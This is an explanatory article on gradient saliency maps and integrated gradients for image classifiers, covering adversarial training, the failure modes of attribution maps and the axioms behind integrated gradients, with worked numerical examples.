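# Saliency Maps and Integrated Gradients: How Adversarial Training Changes What They Highlight

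## What are attribution maps and adversarial training?

An attribution map gives every pixel in an image a score meant to measure how much that pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. Researchers developed these maps to explain models, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers harder to fool by training them on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. Both methods depend on the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input pixels, and adversarial training visibly changes what the maps highlight.

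### From pixels to a score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network is a function that takes this list and returns one raw score per class, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

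P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Here S_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax gives the highest probability to the class with the highest logit, so it never changes the predicted class.

It still matters whether a map explains the logit or the probability. The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog logit went up, or because the cat logit went down while the dog logit stayed the same. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to visualise what a deep classifier had learned.

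The *input gradient* is the list of slopes of one logit with respect to each input number. If the slope at some pixel is 0.01, raising only that pixel by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.001. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. This pass uses backpropagation, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and computes how the logit depends on the pixels rather than how the error depends on the weights.

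For a linear score, w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w, which is the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient differs from image to image and describes the network only near the image where it is computed.

### What the maps are for

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector whose entries are each input feature's contribution to the prediction. They measure the contribution relative to a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of the features (for photographs, usually a black image). They suggest that attributions could help debug a network, or show a doctor which part of a scan led a network to predict a condition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies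 by the snow in the background. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs would not expose this fault, but a good attribution map would, because it would give the snow high scores.

It is hard to judge whether an attribution map is good because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Wang and colleagues point out that the problem is underdetermined, since one prediction has to be divided among thousands of pixel scores. When a map looks wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the method misrepresents the model or the model really relies on something odd. Sundararajan and colleagues give this difficulty as their reason for deriving a method from axioms instead of choosing one by experiment.

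A saliency map scores each pixel by the size of the input gradient at the image. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

### Two things called a saliency map

The term "saliency map" has an older meaning in the study of vision. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace it to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman, in which a map records how conspicuous each place in a scene is and attention moves from the most conspicuous to the least. Itti and Koch's example of something salient is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. More recently, *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) reports new best results in predicting where people look, on a standard benchmark of human gaze.

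A gaze map is accurate if people look where it is bright, while a map that explains a model is accurate if the classifier's output depends on the bright pixels, including pixels no person would look at. The second kind also changes with the network and the class, so one photograph of a dog and a cat can have a "dog" map and a "cat" map. Even within machine learning, people use "saliency map" loosely, and Wang and colleagues apply it to any attribution heatmap. The narrow sense, a map of the input gradient alone, is the useful one for comparison with integrated gradients.

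### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied, usually with changes that people can hardly see, and they named the altered images *adversarial examples*. Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly when noise made them barely readable, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that this weakness is widespread among convolutional networks.

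Why should tiny changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear score. Suppose each pixel may move by at most ε. The most damaging choice moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the small effects add up. The score then shifts by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

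If an image has 1,000 pixels with weights of size 0.01, and ε is 0.1, each pixel can shift the score by only 0.001, but together they can shift it by 1 if every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the changes had random signs, most of their effects would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03. The gap widens with the size of the image, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the random shift only with its square root. Goodfellow and colleagues applied worst-case changes to a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

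For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the *loss* in place of the weights. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, typically the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The method moves every pixel by ε in the direction of that gradient's sign.

The method works, but the linear explanation for it is at best approximate. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a great many small regions of input space. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic can still hold approximately if the slopes change little between regions, and there is some evidence that this happens when ε is small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant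 to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that the one-step method then often lands close to where a more thorough search does.

### How large a change counts as small

The *perturbation budget* ε needs a way of measuring size, and two are common. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels.

- The ℓ∞ budget limits the largest single change: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.
- The ℓ2 budget limits the overall distance: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε.

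A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each allows some changes that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, which is over the ℓ2 budget, while changing only one value by half its range stays within the ℓ2 budget but far exceeds 8/255.

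The worst case for a linear score also depends on the budget. Under ℓ2, the strongest attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. This shifts the score by ε times the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂, rather than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as under ℓ∞.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after the worst allowed change to each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

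min over θ of E ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

where L is the loss, x an image, y its correct label and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Despite the name, the search climbs the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes as follows:

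1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with an original value of 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. If the attack starts it at 125 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, the first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. After the seven steps, training updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label, then attacks the updated network on the next batch.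 Each update needs seven extra gradient computations, so this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

PGD's repeated steps are worth the extra computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large ε, the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, though there could still be a rare perturbation with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

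*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack overestimates it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark, because evaluations often overestimated robustness. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

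In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the best at the same perturbation budget under the harder AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the leading model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at half that budget.

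Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images, though by less than it once did. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found a mean loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.5 on ImageNet. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss is unavoidable in one simple setting. A *standard model* and a *robust model* are the same kind of network, the first with ordinary training and the second with adversarial training. Because their accuracy differs, they must disagree on some images, and a difference between their maps may reflect a real difference in what they use.

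Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the input gradients of both kinds of model, and the robust models' gradients looked far less like noise. Applying both attribution methods to a standard model and a robust one gives four maps of a single photograph, a saliency map and an integrated-gradients map from each model. The question is how these maps differ, and whether the ones that look better to a person are also more informative about the model.

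## What does a gradient saliency map measure, and when does it mislead?

A gradient saliency map measures how strongly a class score responds to a very small change in each pixel. People usually want it to show which pixels led the classifier to its answer. The pixels with the largest gradients are often the same ones, but they can differ for several known reasons.

### Building the map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear score, w·I + b, where I is the image, and take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. Near one particular image I₀, a linear function can also approximate the score of a deep network:

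S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the score, and w is the input gradient. Making the map takes four steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest logit.
2. Run one backward pass from that logit to get the slope for every colour value of every pixel.
3. Discard the signs of the slopes.
4. Give each pixel the largest of its three remaining values, one for each colour channel.

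The pixel in row i and column j gets the score M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where k runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with slopes of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets a score of 0.05. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 slopes, three per pixel, so its map has 1,024 scores.

Without the signs, the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that dropping them can still give a clearer picture, because a ball has negative slopes when it is dark on a bright background and positive slopes when it is white on a dark one. They found the signs worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap the largest slopes at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the heatmap almost black.

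Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability because a probability can also rise when other logits fall. They gave this reason for a different task, generating artificial images that maximise a class's score, where using the probability made the images less clear. They then used the logit for saliency maps too, without a separate argument. The reason only partly applies to saliency maps, because the classifier decides by comparing logits. A pixel that raises the "dog" and "cat" logits equally is bright on the "dog" map but doesn't affect the choice between dog and cat.

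### Finding objects with the map

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the bright pixels fall on the object. They entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which requires a class and a box around the object and allows five guesses per image. Their network was trained only on class labels, not object locations.

The map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so they used colour to find the rest. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as examples of the object's colours, and those below the 30th percentile as examples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then divided the image by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

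The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry and 50.0% on the same dataset for the team's own entry from the year before, which, unlike this method, learned from object locations. So large slopes do tend to fall on the object, but this is weaker evidence about what the classifier used. The colour segmentation also helped locate the object, and an accurate map for a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow would highlight the snow and do badly on this test.

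### Sensitivity is not contribution

The slope at a pixel measures *sensitivity*, the effect on the score of changing the pixel slightly from its current value. *Contribution* is the part of the score that is due to the pixel having that value. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars, using sensitivity to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution to explain what makes it a car in the first place.

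Even when a score is linear, the input with the largest gradient may not contribute the most to it. In the score S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the slopes are 3 and 0.5, so a saliency map gives x₁ six times the value of x₂. But when x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, x₁ adds only 0.3 to the score, while x₂ adds 0.5.

Each input's contribution to a linear score is its weight times its value. *Gradient × input* extends this to deep networks by multiplying each pixel's slope by its value. In networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and without constant bias terms, these products add up exactly to the score, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* points out. With bias terms, they generally do not. However, multiplying by the pixel value can also hide pixels that matter. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never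 appear on the map, however much the classifier depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues give this example and add that an edge in the photograph can show up as an edge in the product even when the slopes have none.

Sensitivity is still the right quantity for some purposes. An attacker who wants to move a logit as far as possible with a small perturbation needs the slope of that logit with respect to each input, so a saliency map is a reasonable guide to where a classifier is easy to disturb. The map misleads when people read it as a list of reasons for the classifier's output.

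### Saturation: a zero slope at a pixel that mattered

The gap between sensitivity and contribution is widest when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x from x = 0 to x = 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the saliency score of x is zero, even though x is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. Gradient × input does not help, since 2 × 0 = 0.

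Inputs can also get a score of zero when an image has more evidence than the classifier needs. For example, in f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), either input alone is enough for the full output. If both are 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both get a score of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom, *Sensitivity(a)*, that rules out this failure. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate this axiom. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, that saliency maps do satisfy the companion rule that a feature the function ignores gets zero attribution. A dark pixel may therefore be one the network ignores or one whose effect has saturated, and the map alone doesn't show which.

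In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that this also happens in a large trained network, the 22-layer GoogLeNet classifier. They scaled the brightness of 30 random ImageNet images from zero up to the original level and recorded the score of the top class. The score levelled off for every image, and for most of them it did so by about a fifth of the original brightness. The logits and the activity of intermediate layers levelled off too, so squashing by the softmax is not the whole explanation.

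The curve along this path can be flat even when individual pixels have large gradients. Its slope at full brightness is the sum of each pixel's value times its gradient, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. In one closely examined image, though, the gradients of the class probability did become very small. A heatmap shows only relative size, so these small gradients look as bright as large ones would.

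That image was of a reflex camera, which the network recognised with probability 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels on its gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers set those regions to black, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the regions were irrelevant and that the gradient was a poor measure of importance. The test shows that the network didn't need those regions to recognise the camera, but it doesn't show that the slopes were wrong, because a slope describes only a small change and blacking out a region is a large one. Integrated gradients address saturation by also using gradients from the part of the path where the score is still rising.

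### Noise: slopes that change from one image to the next

Saliency maps of ordinary classifiers are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. One likely cause is that the gradient changes quickly as the image changes. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each small region where the network is linear, and it can jump at the border between regions.

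In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how these jumps build up with depth. They began with untrained networks that turn one number into another, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, gradients at neighbouring inputs looked similar, as in a random walk, but with 24 layers they looked unrelated, as in white noise.

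Their theorem explains the change. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path counts only if every unit along it is active. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Then half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other. Each further layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common, so after L layers the correlation between their gradients is

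1 / 2^L

For ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, whose connections skip layers. With batch normalisation and suitable scaling, it falls roughly as 1/√L, and the theory gives about 0.7 for a 100-layer network with strong scaling. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, where gradients kept their visible structure in a 50-layer residual network but lost it in a plain network of the same depth.

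These results hold for networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, so the results make noisy gradients plausible in a trained classifier but do not establish them. For more direct evidence, Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. The start and end looked identical to a person, and a trained Inception network classified every step correctly. Yet the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest slope in the image. This example covers only one pixel, but later work agrees with it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives, for a single-layer model, that the map becomes unstable when the gradient varies rapidly as the input changes, and finds noisy, diffuse maps in classifiers with ordinary training.

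### Averaging the noise away

If the slope at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points may be more useful. This is the idea of *SmoothGrad*, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient map M_c each time, and averages the results:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) × Σ M_c(x + g_k), for k = 1 to n

Each g_k is a new vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the original experiments, a σ of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and the map changed little beyond 50 samples. A map then needs about 50 backward passes instead of one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 samples, with noise of 5–20%.

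A less obvious drawback is that the average describes a different function from the original network. Sarpong and Commey show that, as the number of samples grows, the average of the signed slopes converges to the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of it. If one discards the signs before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For a pixel whose slope is +1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the unsigned average is 1, so the fluctuation is counted as importance.

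The noisy copies can also contain pixel values outside the valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.15 pushes a pixel at 0.95 above 1 in about 37% of the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add noise of their own, and proposes limiting the sampling to avoid them.

The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the speckle it averages out may be a faithful picture of a network that depends on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still calls the question unsettled. Adversarial examples lend this possibility some support, because they show that networks respond strongly to patterns that look like noise to a person. If the speckle is faithful,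 averaging could hide a real weakness of the classifier while making its map look more sensible.

Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the *training* images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Training with noise changes the network's weights, so these cleaner maps come from a different classifier.

### Arbitrariness: the map can change while the predictions stay fixed

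Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. The amount added need not be constant, and can be any function g of the image as long as every logit gets the same amount:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_j exp(S_j + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

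The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit is now ∇S_c + ∇g. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will probably be the brightest on every saliency map, even though it affects the predictions no more than before.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried this out on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They changed every logit by adding a multiple of the activity in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. They made maps with Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses gradients at a late layer. In the maps from logits, the highlighted region moved to the top-left corner, whether the image showed a football or a dog, while in the maps from probabilities it stayed where it was. Further training would not remove the extra term, because the term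 does not affect the loss.

Two networks that give the same probabilities for every possible image can have completely different saliency maps, so the logit gradient is not determined by the classifier's predictions alone. The gradient does describe the logit correctly, since the altered logit depends on the top-left corner. Maps of ordinary networks may still be meaningful, because nobody adds such a term to them on purpose.

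Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary maps have any recognisable structure when training does not require it. They hypothesise that a logit also behaves like an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class. The logit gradient would then point towards more typical images. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One network had a penalty that brought this implicit density closer to the data, and a second had a penalty that did the reverse. The first network's gradients looked more like the objects, while the second's were the noisiest. However, a third network with a simple penalty on the size of its gradients also had clear maps, and a separate classifier recognised images generated from it more easily than images generated from the first network. The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler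 explanation, that smoother scores give cleaner maps.

Their advice is to avoid logit gradients altogether. Using probabilities does remove the added term, as the gradient shows:

∇P_c = P_c × Σ_k P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

Only differences between logit gradients appear here, so any shared ∇g cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same form for Grad-CAM. When the classifier gives the chosen class a probability of 99%, the weights P_k of the other classes total only 0.01, and the slopes shrink accordingly. After rescaling, the map mostly contrasts the chosen class with the next most probable classes. This is narrower than explaining why the image looks like a dog.

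Researchers disagree about whether to use logits or probabilities. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that attributions computed from logits located the relevant region better, and that the choice markedly changed the results of gradient methods.

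The gradient of the loss can also mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a very fine ripple, ε sin(mx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by as much as 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001. Unlike a shift shared by all the logits, the ripple alters the predictions very slightly. Averaging over nearby images would largely remove the ripple, but not a smooth shared shift.

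The logit maps of a standard model and a robust one could differ partly because of a term that all the classes' logits share, which doesn't affect either model's decisions. Mapping the difference between two logits, such as "dog" minus "cat", would cancel that term.

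## How do integrated gradients work, and what do they guarantee?

Integrated gradients compare a classifier's output for an image with its output for the baseline, and divide the difference among the pixels. They do this using the gradients at every point on a straight line from the baseline to the image, which avoids the saturation that affects saliency maps.

### The formula

Write x for the image, x′ for the baseline and F for the output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel i as

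IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The number α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. If the baseline is black, the points in between are darker copies of the image. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to pixel i over all these copies, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the image. Multiplying them gives the pixel's share of the change in output, just as multiplying average speed by duration gives distance.

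Each attribution has a sign, so the map shows which pixels raised the output and which lowered it. For a colour photograph, a pixel's attribution is the sum of the values for its three colour channels. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from retinal scans, and found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges. They concluded that the network focused on the boundary of a lesion.

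### What the baseline is for

People usually judge whether something caused an outcome by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. In integrated gradients, the baseline provides that comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the attributions then add up to approximately the input's score, rather than just the difference between two scores.

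The baseline should contain no signal, in addition to producing an output near zero. An adversarially altered photograph of a microscope can have an "elephant" score of zero, but if it were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the map would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of pure noise can both serve as baselines, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

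The attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. Each result is correct for its baseline, so a map means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

### A two-pixel example

Take a score that levels off, like the one-variable example of saturation, but with two pixels:

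F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂)

The baseline is (0, 0), where the score F is 0, and the input is (1, 2), where F is 1. F is flat at the input, so its gradient there is (0, 0). Saliency maps and gradient × input therefore both assign zero to each pixel.

The points on the line from the baseline to the input are (α, 2α), which makes x₁ + 0.5·x₂ equal to 2α. Up to α = ½ the score is still rising and the gradient is (1, 0.5). After that the gradient is (0, 0). The average slopes are therefore 0.5 and 0.25. The first pixel moved by 1 and the second by 2, so the attributions are

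IG₁ = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and IG₂ = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

The attributions add up to 1, the full change in the output. The second pixel has half the slope of the first but changed twice as much, so the two get equal credit. Using only the gradient at the baseline would have given each pixel 1, for a total of 2, which is too high because the score does not keep rising at its initial rate.

### From an integral to a finite sum

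For a deep network nobody works out the integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

The algorithm takes five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, an output to explain and a number of points m.
2. Create the m images between the baseline and the input.
3. Run each one through the network and compute its input gradient.
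4. Average the m gradients and multiply by x − x′, pixel by pixel.
5. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If they are not close, increase m and start again.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that computing the gradient 20 to 300 times usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct value, which is the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. A saliency map needs only one gradient computation.

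It also matters where the points lie. In the two-pixel example, four points at the midpoints of four equal steps give the exact answer:

| α | Point | F | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | (0.125, 0.25) | 0.25 | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.375 | (0.375, 0.75) | 0.75 | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.625 | (0.625, 1.25) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0.875 | (0.875, 1.75) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The average gradient is (0.5, 0.25), as before. The formula above uses the right-hand end of each step instead, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The point α = 0.5 falls on the kink, where most software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero. Only one of the four gradients is then non-zero, so each pixel gets 0.25 and the total is 0.5 instead of 1. This error shows up in the check in step 5. With 20 points the total is 0.9, and with 300 it is about 0.993.

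The check misses errors that cancel, such as when one pixel's attribution is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low. A theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) shows that the gap between the total and F(x) − F(x′) is exactly the numerical error in the integral of the total slope along the line. It is safer to check whether the individual scores stop changing as m grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for a related method, which divides the output change among 16,384 routes through a network instead of among pixels. With a black baseline and 1,012 images of 3s, the total was within 1% at 8 steps. The ranking of the top routes took longer to settle. At 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 0.9 with the ranking at 512 steps for the vast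 majority of images.

How many steps a network needs depends on how sharply its slope changes along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a left-endpoint sum. If s(α) is the quantity to integrate, the bound is

½ × Σ |s′(α_k)| × (α_{k+1} − α_k)²

If the steps are equal, doubling their number roughly halves this bound. The paper's algorithm places the points to minimise the bound, so more of them fall where the slope changes fastest. The derivation assumes that the slope changes smoothly, but the slope of a ReLU network's logit jumps, as in the two-pixel example. Language models can need many more steps than image classifiers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for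 a Qwen model.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by properties that they think any attribution should have. Write A_i(x, x′, F) for the score that some method gives pixel i. There are six axioms:

- *Sensitivity (a)*, which plain gradients violate: a pixel that changes the output on its own gets a non-zero score. If x_j = x′_j for every j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(x, x′, F) ≠ 0.
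- *Sensitivity (b)*, or *dummy*: a pixel that the function ignores gets zero. If ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere, then A_i(x, x′, F) = 0.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. If F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G).
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the change in output. Σ_i A_i(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. A(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A(x, x′, F) + b·A(x, x′, G).
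- *Symmetry preservation*: interchangeable pixels with equal values get equal scores. If swapping pixels i and j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(x, x′, F) = A_j(x, x′, F).

Most of these properties are easy to prove for integrated gradients. A pixel that doesn't affect the function's output has a slope of zero all along the line. Slopes depend only on the function, not on how it is coded, and the slope of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their slopes. If two interchangeable pixels have equal values at the start and at the end, they stay equal all along the straight line, so their slopes are equal too.

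Implementation invariance is the axiom that rules out DeepLIFT, a rival method that passes differences from a reference input back through the layers in place of slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second for both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

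Despite implementation invariance, integrated gradients computed from logits can highlight pixels that have no effect on the predictions, just as a saliency map can. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, but by linearity it also adds that function's integrated gradients to the map.

### Why the attributions add up

The proof of completeness is short. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line, so that h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

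h′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating the slope of h gives the total change in h:

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα = Σ_i IG_i(x)

The pixel attributions therefore include any rise in the score along the path, even if the score has levelled off by the time the path reaches the image. Sensitivity (a) also follows. Pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution because x_i − x′_i = 0, so if only one pixel differs, it must receive the whole change in the score.

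Because of completeness, the scores have the same unit as the network's output, so adding them up over part of an input gives that part's contribution to the output. Sums over a saliency map don't have this meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. In one molecule, they found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

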